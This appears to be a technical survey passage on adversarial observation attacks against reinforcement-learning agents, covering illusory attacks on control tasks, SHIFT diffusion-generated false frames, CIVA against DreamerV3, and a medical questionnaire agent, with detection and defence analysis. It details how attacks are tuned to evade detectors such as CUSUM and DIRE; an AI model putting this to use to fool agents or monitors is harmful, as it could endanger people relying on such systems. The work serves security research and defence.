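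The attack requires some randomness in the environment. If a deterministic game always starts in the same state and the victim never acts randomly, only one normal history exists, and a perfect attacker would have to show the victim the true observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfect illusory attack. CartPole has very little randomness, since every starting value is within 0.05 of zero, but this is enough because an unbalanced pole quickly magnifies small differences.

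The theory assumes endless episodes, but a CartPole episode ends when the real pole falls. Under the perfect attack, episodes end after 30 steps on average instead of 500, while the victim still sees an upright pole. Anyone who checked the logs would find these early endings strange, but by then the attack would have succeeded.

### Training an attacker to stay consistent

When a perfect attack is impossible or does little damage, the attacker can learn an approximate one. Franzmeyer and colleagues use dual ascent, which turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts its weight $\lambda$ during training. The attacker's reward at each step is

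$$r^{\text{adv}}_t = -r_t - \lambda\,\|o_t - p(o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\|_2^2$$

where $p(o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ is now the next observation that the physics simulator predicts from the previous false one. The weight changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar d - \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\bar d$ is the average squared error over the last 50 steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. If $\bar d$ is 0.05, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 1, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.04 at each update. It keeps rising until the attacker becomes consistent enough, and falls again if the attacker is more consistent than necessary.

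The victims trained with PPO for a million steps and the attackers for 4 million. Training an illusory attacker took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for SA-RL. During an attack, both need only one pass through a network per step.

The squared error is a rough substitute for the KL divergence. The two are proportional if transitions have Gaussian noise of fixed size. But the four tasks in the experiments have deterministic physics, so any deviation makes the true divergence infinite. The trained attacks therefore lack the guarantee that the definition suggests.

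The penalty also checks only one transition at a time. Suppose an environment normally shows A or B at random with equal probability, and the attacker instead repeats the sequence A, A, B, B. Half of all As are still followed by an A and half by a B, as they should be. But every A now has a B two steps later, which a detector with a longer memory would soon notice.

Computing the real constraint is difficult because it covers whole histories. With ten possible observations and two actions, there are about $10^{13}$ histories of ten steps. *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Jain, 2024) extended the exact formulation to only two time steps, in a specially built environment. Estimating the divergence from samples doesn't solve the problem, because the error of a standard type of estimator shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is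 the number of dimensions. In HalfCheetah, where the agent observes 17 numbers, halving the error takes about 38 times as much data.

### How much damage remains

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the attacks on four control tasks, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. Their detector uses CUSUM to accumulate the scores from Haider and colleagues' detector, and they set its threshold to give false alarms in about 3% of clean episodes. The perturbation budget was 0.2 for SA-RL and the trained illusory attacker and 1 for the perfect attack, on a scale where the largest normal observation is 1. The table gives average returns and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

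| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189.4 (3.2%) | −1,387.0 (100%) | −980.0 (3.6%) | −1,204.8 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500.0 (3.2%) | 9.3 (100%) | 11.0 (3.7%) | 30.1 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,594.6 (3.1%) | −1,643.8 (100%) | −240.6 (0%) | 5.9 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958.1 (2.8%) | −761.5 (95.6%) | −260.9 (1.6%) | 679.2 (3.1%) |

To see how much stealth reduces the damage, we can divide each illusory attack's damage by SA-RL's. In HalfCheetah, the illusory attack lowers the return by 2,835 and SA-RL lowers it by 4,238, so the illusory attack does 67% as much damage. The next table also includes attacks with a smaller budget of 0.05, which are compared with SA-RL at that budget. The perfect attack is compared with SA-RL at a budget of 0.2.

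| Task | Illusory, budget 0.05 | Illusory, budget 0.2 | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 55% | 66% | 85% |
| CartPole | 99% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Hopper | 92% | 71% | 16% |

On these tasks, an attacker can avoid this detector and still do more than half the damage it could do otherwise. In CartPole, avoiding detection reduces the damage by almost nothing, because any lasting confusion makes the pole fall.

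The need to look normal does not fully explain the missing third of the damage in Pendulum. The perfect attack is harder to detect in theory and needs no training, yet it does more damage than the trained one, probably because its larger perturbation budget lets the false pendulum move far from the real one. The trained attacker has to keep its false observations both consistent with earlier ones and close to the truth, and the second requirement may limit the damage more than the first.

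Hopper is the opposite case. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the robot moves its foot much the same way whatever it observes. If so, a believable false history barely disturbs its hopping, and an attacker has to show it something more unusual.

A more damaging attack can also be harder to detect. With a budget of 0.05, an older attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation lowered the CartPole return only from 500 to 485, but the detector flagged 87% of its episodes. The illusory attack with the same budget lowered the return to 12.9, and the detector flagged 1.5% of its episodes. However, the detector had much more time to catch the weaker attack, whose episodes lasted about 485 steps instead of 13.

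### What an alarm is worth

Franzmeyer and colleagues' detection-adjusted score counts only undetected episodes. On this score, SA-RL's damage in HalfCheetah falls from 100% to zero, while the illusory attack's stays at 67%. In Hopper, SA-RL keeps about 4% and the illusory attack about 70%.

This assumes that an alarm prevents all the damage in its episode. If a late alarm prevents only a share $f$ of the damage, SA-RL is still the more harmful attack when $f$ is below about 0.33 in HalfCheetah, 0.35 in Pendulum and 0.31 in Hopper. An attacker who expects the operator to respond slowly would therefore do better to ignore stealth. In CartPole, the illusory attack does nearly as much damage as SA-RL, so it is the better choice even if alarms prevent very little of the damage.

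The score can also understate the value of stealth, because it treats each episode separately. An operator who discovers an attack may repair the system and prevent all later attacks as well.

### What people noticed

In the human study, participants judged 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames each and 24 CartPole clips of 10 frames each. All the participants were graduate students, and none knew the purpose of the study.

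| Clips | Judged suspicious, both tasks | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| SA-RL | 81% | 96% | 67% |
| Illusory | 32% | 37% | 28% |

People clearly noticed SA-RL attacks, particularly in the longer Pendulum clips. They were about as suspicious of illusory attacks as of unattacked clips, but they were much worse at detection than the software, with a false-alarm rate of 34% compared with 3%. Someone who knows the system well might do better than a student seeing it for the first time.

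Franzmeyer and colleagues report ten participants, but every percentage for a single task is a multiple of 1/54, which fits nine people judging six clips of each kind. Each published uncertainty is a third of its percentage, so it doesn't measure sampling error properly. If we treat all the judgements as independent, the difference between illusory and unattacked clips has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The study was therefore too small to rule out that people have a modest ability to spot illusory attacks.

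### Too few alarms

In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of clean episodes but none of the illusory ones. An attack that looked perfectly normal would have triggered alarms in about 3% of episodes, so the lack of alarms is itself evidence of an attack. One episode without an alarm is very weak evidence, but 150 in a row would be about 100 times as likely under attack as without one.

A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might detect the attack much sooner. The attacker is rewarded in training for observations that match the simulator's predictions, so it may have learned to show movements that are easier to predict than real running. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector would miss this because it raises an alarm only when the scores are high.

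It is also unclear whether the illusory attack looks suspicious in CartPole, where it triggered alarms in 3.7% of 11-step episodes. If false alarms were spread evenly over 500 clean steps, fewer than 0.1% of episodes that short would trigger one, so 3.7% would be quite high. But the perfect attack, which looks normal by construction, triggered alarms in 3.1% of episodes that averaged 30 steps. False alarms may therefore come mostly near the start of an episode, in which case the illusory attack's rate isn't unusual.

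### One detector is not every detector

Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ to the detector they used, so their low detection rates apply mainly to that detector. According to *ICML Rebuttal illusory attacks*, a draft of the replies to reviewers, a reviewer of an earlier version objected that its detector assessed each transition separately instead of accumulating evidence. The later version addresses this objection by using CUSUM, but the scores it accumulates still come from one-step predictions.

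A detector can also look stronger in published results than it is. Mittag and colleagues describe a test on Lunar Lander in which one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, hardly better than guessing, once the comparison accounted for drift in its scores during an episode. An attack that evades a detector with a high published AUC may therefore have evaded a weak detector.

Franzmeyer and two others from the group later helped develop DEXTER, a detector that looks for patterns over several steps. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* argues that one-step prediction errors can miss disturbances that are correlated over time, such as the constant error from a smudge on a camera lens. Its benchmark adds noise in which each value depends on earlier ones, and DEXTER detected this noise more reliably than Haider and colleagues' detector. An illusory attack that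 is consistent over one step but not over several should be vulnerable to the same approach, although an attacker trained to hide is much harder to detect than correlated noise.

*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) provides a more direct test, but on simulated control systems instead of trained agents. Its detector uses TimesFM, a forecasting network pretrained on many other time series. The TimesFM detector caught attacks designed to evade detectors based on a model of the system, while a conventional detector raised no more alarms than normal. In another test, the attacker replayed old sensor readings from a linear system. The conventional detector raised alarms for only three steps, while TimesFM continued to raise them. TimesFM also had a lower false alarm rate in that system, at 0.5% compared with 2.8%. But neither TimesFM nor any other detector could catch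 a perfect illusory attack from the observations and actions alone.

### What the attacker has to know

The attackers in these experiments have the environment's simulator, so they know exactly how each false observation should follow from the last. Someone attacking a real robot would have to learn this from data and would make errors. Suppose the victim's sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attacker's model is off by 0.01 at every step. Each step gives the defender only 0.005 nats of evidence, but this adds up to 1.5 nats over a 300-step episode. A detector designed for this form of error, with a 3% false alarm rate, would catch about 44% of attacked episodes.

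Rani and Franceschetti reach a similar conclusion for learning agents, since their detection guarantee depends on whether the victim knows the system better than the attacker does. An attacker who can interfere with training may not need an accurate model. Lu and colleagues point out that randomly perturbing the victim's observations during training is far easier than building a convincing false environment.

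Consistency is harder to learn when observations have many dimensions. *CIVA* tested a simplified version of its attack on agents that act from images. The attack reduced a walking robot's return by 16.5% and a Pong score from 21 to 16, with changes of up to 24 grey levels per pixel. This version penalises each frame separately, so the results are weak evidence of how well the full method would work on images.

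### Defences that use more than the observations

Standard defenses do little against illusory attacks. In an earlier version of the experiments, the illusory attack achieved 67% of the maximum damage on the researchers' own scale, averaged over the four tasks. Adding random noise to the victim's observations lowered this to 59%. Training the victim against SA-RL lowered it to 65%, and training against an illusory attacker lowered it to 64%. The perfect attack did more damage when the victim had trained against SA-RL, at 65% compared with 57% without that training.

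A victim that receives its true reward during the episode has a much better chance of detecting the attack. Under the perfect attack on HalfCheetah, the victim sees itself running normally, which should earn about 8.6 per step, but its real reward is close to zero. An early reviewer raised this objection, and the researchers answered that they were studying the standard case, in which the agent observes rewards only during training. That assumption is reasonable for many deployed systems, but an operator could often measure something closely related to the reward, such as the distance a robot has travelled. This defence is more limited in CartPole, which gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so the rewards would look normal until the end.

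Engineers sometimes protect control systems by adding a watermark, a small secret signal, to the commands. Rani and Franceschetti describe using watermarks to detect replayed sensor data, which doesn't respond to the new signal. An illusory attacker is harder to catch this way because its simulation responds to the victim's actions. Hiding those actions from the attacker wouldn't necessarily help, since in a deterministic task such as CartPole, an attacker who sees the true state before and after a step can work out which way the victim pushed. A watermark is more promising in a noisy system, where the victim knows the signal exactly and the attacker has to guess it.

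Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting some of the victim's sensors so that an attacker can't alter them. In CartPole, they protected either the cart readings or the pole readings, and taught the victim to rely on the protected readings by training it against an attacker. Both versions helped, but protecting the pole readings helped more. With a trustworthy pole angle, the mirrored start no longer works as designed, because the victim would see the real pole falling while the false readings showed a cart under a balanced pole.

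## Observations that are false but believable: attacks on agents that see images

An illusory attacker has to work out what the victim should see next. In CartPole this means predicting four numbers, but an agent that acts from images may receive thousands of pixels at every step. Most attackers of such agents have used a simpler rule that limits how much each pixel may change.

That limit can rule out a convincing false image and allow an obvious but harmless one. Suppose a pedestrian covers 40 pixels of an 84-by-84 greyscale image and is 100 grey levels darker than the road. Painting the pedestrian out leaves a natural picture of an empty road. Noise of 15 grey levels on every pixel is easy to see but leaves the pedestrian in place. Yet the removal is nearly seven times as large as the noise under $L_\infty$ and half as large under $L_2$, so which change is bigger depends on the norm.

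### Rotations and shifts

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that exceed any tight limit on how much each pixel may change but barely alter the picture. For example, if a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels go from black to white, which is the largest change possible. Korkmaz shifted Atari screens by one or two pixels, rotated them by a few degrees, tilted their perspective, blurred them, changed their brightness and contrast, or added compression artefacts. The attacker applies the same change to every frame and needs no access to the victim's network.

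Korkmaz used LPIPS to measure how different the altered screens looked. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network, and a score of 0 means no difference. In all five games, tilting the perspective did at least as much damage as the Carlini-Wagner method and had a lower LPIPS. In Pong, both made the victim lose almost every point, with an LPIPS of 0.014 for the tilt and 0.61 for Carlini-Wagner. This comparison probably overstates the tilt's advantage, because Yanchao Sun and colleagues had already beaten Pong victims with changes of a twentieth of one grey level.

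Agents trained to withstand small pixel changes mostly did no better than ordinary ones. In Pong, they lost at least 99% of the score they could lose under every transformation except blurring. Some increases in brightness made the score of one such agent collapse but hardly affected an ordinary agent. In the game Bank Heist, however, blurring made one agent with this training lose only 0.3% of the score it could lose, while an ordinary agent lost 98%.

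A tilted Pong screen still shows the ball in the right place relative to the paddle, so a defence that restores the normal picture can help. One such defence, DMBP, rebuilds the current frame from the victim's recent observations using a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. When Xiaolin Sun and colleagues shifted the Pong screen by one pixel, an undefended victim lost every point, but one with DMBP scored 17.8. They also object that people can easily see a three-degree rotation, which Korkmaz considered imperceptible. Neither paper reports testing this with viewers.

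### Four properties of a false image

Xiaolin Sun and colleagues designed the SHIFT attack to get past such defences by changing what the picture shows. They first define valid states as those that some way of playing could reach.

- A false observation is **realistic** if it lies within a small Euclidean distance of a valid state.
- It is **semantics-changing** if the nearest valid state is not the true one.
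- It is **history-aligned** if the nearest valid state could follow the victim's last few observations.
- A series of observations is **trajectory-faithful** if its total distance from the true states is small.

A Pong screen with faint noise looks realistic, but the nearest valid screen is still the true one, so a perfect denoiser would recover it. If the attacker moves the ball instead, the nearest valid screen has the ball in the wrong place, and the denoiser would leave it there.

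History alignment is a weaker condition than the illusory constraint, because it only requires each observation to be possible, however improbable. An attacker could satisfy it by showing a rare event at every step, although the whole sequence would look very strange.

The paper argues that current attacks achieve only two of three properties: changing the meaning, fitting the history and staying close to the truth. It calls this a fundamental trilemma but doesn't prove that the three conflict, so an attack that achieves all three might exist. The properties may be compatible in some scenes. For example, if the attacker hides a pedestrian before the victim first sees them, the pedestrian doesn't suddenly vanish, and the rest of the picture can stay true.

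### Editing the scene or inventing one

SHIFT uses a diffusion model trained on normal play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. Left alone, the model would produce something close to the true frame, which would do no harm. The attacker therefore steers the image while the model is removing the noise, towards images that lower

$$Q^\pi\big(s_t,\, \pi(\tilde s_t)\big)$$

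where $s_t$ is the true state and $\tilde s_t$ the false image. The victim chooses its action from the false image, but the true state determines what that action is worth. If a pedestrian is on the crossing, driving on has a low value, so the attacker favours images that make the victim drive on.

This steering can make the image look unnatural. To correct that, the attacker uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reproduces normal frames. The autoencoder reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so the attacker adjusts the image to reduce the reproduction error.

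The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O gives the diffusion model the true history, so it produces an edited version of the real scene, such as the same street without the pedestrian. A victim that saw the pedestrian a moment ago could notice the disappearance. SHIFT-I gives the model the false history that the victim has already seen, so each false frame follows from the previous one. The false frames may show the car past the crossing while the real car is still approaching.

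SHIFT-I is not fully consistent either. It leaves out the victim's last action when steering a frame, to give the model more freedom, so the frame may show the result of an action the victim didn't take. PEDM and ACTI might detect this because they predict the result of each action, but the paper didn't test them.

Generating a frame takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 for PGD. The paper describes 0.2 seconds as fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari victim that makes 15 decisions per second has only 0.067 seconds for each one.

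### Damage under each defence

The table gives average returns over ten episodes with SHIFT active at every step. With no attack or defense, the victim agent scores 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway (a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road), and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Victim's defence | Pong: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | Freeway: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | AirSim: SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
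| None (DQN) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the victim to withstand small pixel changes, while DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models. The paper describes returns being cut by more than half in various environments, but in Freeway the SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN victims still earned 57% and 59% of the undefended victim's normal return. The paper's table doesn't give the defended victims' unattacked returns, so the defence itself may have caused part of each loss.

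In AirSim, the diffusion defences helped against SHIFT-O but not against SHIFT-I, probably because they rely on the victim's history. SHIFT-O edits the true scene, so parts of the history contradict the edit, but under SHIFT-I the whole history is false and the defence reconstructs the false scene.

As a second protection, DP-DQN considers several states that the victim might be in and takes the action with the best worst-case value. Suppose driving on is worth 10 on an empty road and −100 if there is a pedestrian, while braking is worth 2 either way. If both states are possible, the victim brakes. But if SHIFT-I has shown the victim only empty roads, the pedestrian may not be among the states considered.

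Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, investigate why this kind of defence works. The victim can use worst-case reasoning when it learns its Q-values, when it acts, or both. On a small grid task, adding it to the learning target gave a smaller gain than using it to act. Training on attacked data without worst-case reasoning did about as well as ordinary Q-learning. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from caution when acting, which adds computation to every decision.

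SHIFT can also steer the victim at only the quarter of steps where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is largest. With SHIFT-O, the victim sees true frames at the other steps. Against DMBP, this cut the Pong return to −9.8, but in the shooting game Doom it lowered the return only from 75.4 to 65.4, whereas steering at every step lowered it to −184.8. SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames between the steered ones, so its attack rate is 100%, although the paper lists it as 25%.

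In Freeway, SHIFT-I did more damage to the undefended victim when it steered fewer frames, leaving a return of 6.2 instead of 12.2. Much of the harm may therefore come simply from hiding the real game. Showing the victim a recording of an unrelated game would have been a useful control.

### What the similarity scores measure

The paper uses four scores for stealth. Reconstruction error is the Euclidean distance between a frame and the autoencoder's copy of it. The Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material and measures how much of it has to move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. SSIM compares two images in small windows:

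$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_x m_y + a}{m_x^2 + m_y^2 + a} \cdot \frac{2 v_{xy} + b}{v_x + v_y + b}$$

The first fraction compares the average brightness $m$ of images $x$ and $y$ in a window. The second compares their patterns, using the variance $v$ of each and the covariance $v_{xy}$ between them. Both $a$ and $b$ are small constants. Identical images score 1. The fourth score is LPIPS. The table shows results for DP-DQN victims in Freeway.

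| Attack | Return | Reconstruction error | Wasserstein (× 0.001) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 grey level | 30.0 | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| PGD, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| PA-AD, 15 grey levels | 29.0 | 6.06 | 1.34 | 0.589 | 0.237 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 9.32 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.074 |
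| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

SHIFT did far more damage than the other attacks. PGD limited to one grey level of change was stealthier than SHIFT-I on three of the four stealth measures, although Xiaolin Sun and colleagues describe SHIFT as stealthier on all of them.

SSIM barely falls for the changes that matter here. SHIFT-I can show the victim different traffic and still score 0.990, because most of the screen is unchanging road. Shifting the whole screen by one pixel lowers SSIM to 0.605, even though the traffic is the same, because every edge is slightly out of place.

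The low reconstruction errors are expected, because SHIFT reduces this same error while generating each frame. They may even make the attack detectable. Noise of one grey level hardly changes a frame, so clean frames probably have an error of about 3.4, more than three times SHIFT's. A detector that flags unusually low errors might catch both versions, just as an unusually low number of alarms could expose the illusory attack in HalfCheetah.

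A low Wasserstein distance isn't proof of stealth either, since a frozen screen would score zero. The paper tested two detectors that monitor this distance, one of them a form of CUSUM. Both missed SHIFT, but also the rotation and the shift. They caught a one-grey-level attack with an average distance of 0.88 and missed SHIFT-O at 0.89, so the average doesn't predict detection. The paper reports results only as "detected" or "undetected", without detection or false-alarm rates.

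Another detector, DIRE, looks for images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of the model's unsteered frames but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's. Its classifier had trained on unsteered frames, so training it on SHIFT's output might close much of this gap.

### Agents that remember what they saw

*CIVA* attacks DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned model of its world and carries a memory from step to step. *ARB4WM* points out that most earlier attack studies concern agents without such a model. The attacker can read the victim's network but can alter only the current image, not the memory, the actions or the environment. It can't use future frames and has time for only a few gradient steps per frame. It may change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels.

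The paper describes a conflict between budget, effect and stealth. The victim's memory tends to smooth out isolated noise, so the attacker needs either larger changes or changes that push in the same direction for many frames. Recomputing the noise at every frame makes it flicker.

Before the attack, CIVA computes 600 perturbations that lower the victim's own estimate of its future return, and extracts the 32 recurring patterns that explain most of them. During the attack, it only adjusts the mixture of these patterns, and does so gradually. In the table, flicker is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next, in grey levels per pixel.

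| Attack | Walker: return | Flicker | SSIM | Pong: return | Flicker | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | – | 1 | 21 | – | 1 |
| Largest action change | 935 | 9.1 | 0.75 | 7 | 4.4 | 0.86 |
| One fixed pattern | 731 | 0 | 0.66 | 18 | 0 | 0.34 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 20.0 | 0.35 | 17 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| "Illusory" | 795 | 11.0 | 0.45 | 16 | 9.6 | 0.60 |
| CIVA | 704 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

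CIVA did the most damage in both tasks, though in Crafter, a survival game, it tied with the fixed pattern. Both lowered the return from 10.1 to 7.1, but CIVA's images were much closer to the originals, with an SSIM of 0.97 compared with 0.53. The attacks began after 200 of 1,000 steps, so the walker lost about a third of what it would otherwise have earned during the attack.

The paper reports the Pong result as an 86% drop, but Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so the victim lost 43% of the points it could lose. All the Pong averages are whole numbers, which is very unlikely for averages of five games.

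Two of the rival attacks differ from the originals. The "Illusory" version penalises individual frames instead of whole histories, so in SHIFT's terms it favours faithfulness rather than the alignment that the original requires. The PA-AD version learns the perturbation directly instead of splitting the task between a director and an actor. It reduced the Pong victim's score by only four points, although the original made a DQN victim lose every point with a budget about 470 times smaller. DreamerV3 may be more robust than DQN, but the weaker attack could also explain part of the difference.

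Tests of CIVA's parts on the walker show the trade-off more directly. Removing gradual mixing increased the drop in return from 26.1% to 26.8% but nearly tripled flicker. Optimising every pixel separately raised SSIM from 0.71 to 0.91 and halved the damage. Replacing the 32 patterns with random ones cut the drop to 6.9%.

The paper didn't test a detector, and low flicker could make an attack easier for some detectors to catch. The fixed pattern doesn't flicker, but a defender can make it stand out from the moving scene by averaging many frames. CIVA's patterns also change slowly and always come from the same set of 32.

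### Answers a doctor would believe

In a medical questionnaire, an observation is believable if it could describe a real patient. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Peizhuo Liu (2025) attacked an agent that asks up to eight questions and then predicts whether a person will die within four years. The data came from a US health survey with 50 items per person.

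Liu wrote 247 rules for plausible answers and corrected any answers that broke them. For instance, if an attack changed a man's answers to say he was pregnant, the correction changed the pregnancy answer back. Liu tested six attacks, each with seven budgets, on the answers of 1,000 people whose risk the agent had predicted correctly. On average across the budgets, FGSM changed 33% of predictions and AutoAttack, which combines several methods, changed 65%.

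These averages include budgets so large that anyone would notice the changes. Liu scaled every answer to between −1 and 1, so the largest budget, 2.0, lets an attack change any answer to any other. The smallest, 0.1, lets it change an age by about three years, and AutoAttack still changed 36.5% of predictions at that budget. But many of the questions are yes-or-no. If "no" is −1, a change of 0.1 gives −0.9, and unless the correction step rounds that value, it matches no answer a patient could give.

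Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in producing plausible answers. That figure means 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed a check of allowed ranges, not that 97.6% of altered patients looked plausible. Some of the example rules concern blood glucose and blood pressure, which aren't among the 50 items. Liu didn't test other detectors, such as one that flags uncertain predictions.

A plausible value can still be false. One attack changed a 25-year-old patient's body mass index from 35 to 18, and the correction raised it to 22.5. That value is normal, but weighing the patient would show that it was wrong.

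### What a second sensor would reveal

SSIM and LPIPS compare the false image with the true one, which the victim doesn't have. They are more relevant to a defender with a second camera that the attacker can't reach. SHIFT-I is especially vulnerable to such a defender, because a single true frame can expose the invented scene. SHIFT-O is harder to catch by comparing whole images, since it may alter only a small part of the picture. A radar that detects a pedestrian on a crossing that looks empty in the image would still reveal the attack.

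The defender could also compare the actions the victim would choose from each camera. In the Freeway test, SHIFT-O changed the victim's action on 22.8% of steps and SHIFT-I on 51.4%. Suppose the two cameras normally lead to different actions on 3% of steps, and the defender feeds each disagreement into CUSUM with a threshold of 8. If steps are independent, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 28 steps for SHIFT-O and 7 for SHIFT-I, or about 1.9 and 0.5 seconds at 15 decisions per second. PGD with one grey level changed only 3.5% of actions, so this comparison would hardly detect it, but it also did little damage.

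A short attack could still succeed. With the detector tuned to SHIFT-O, three disagreements in a row add only 6.1 nats, which isn't enough to trigger an alarm, and a few wrong actions may be enough to make a car hit someone.
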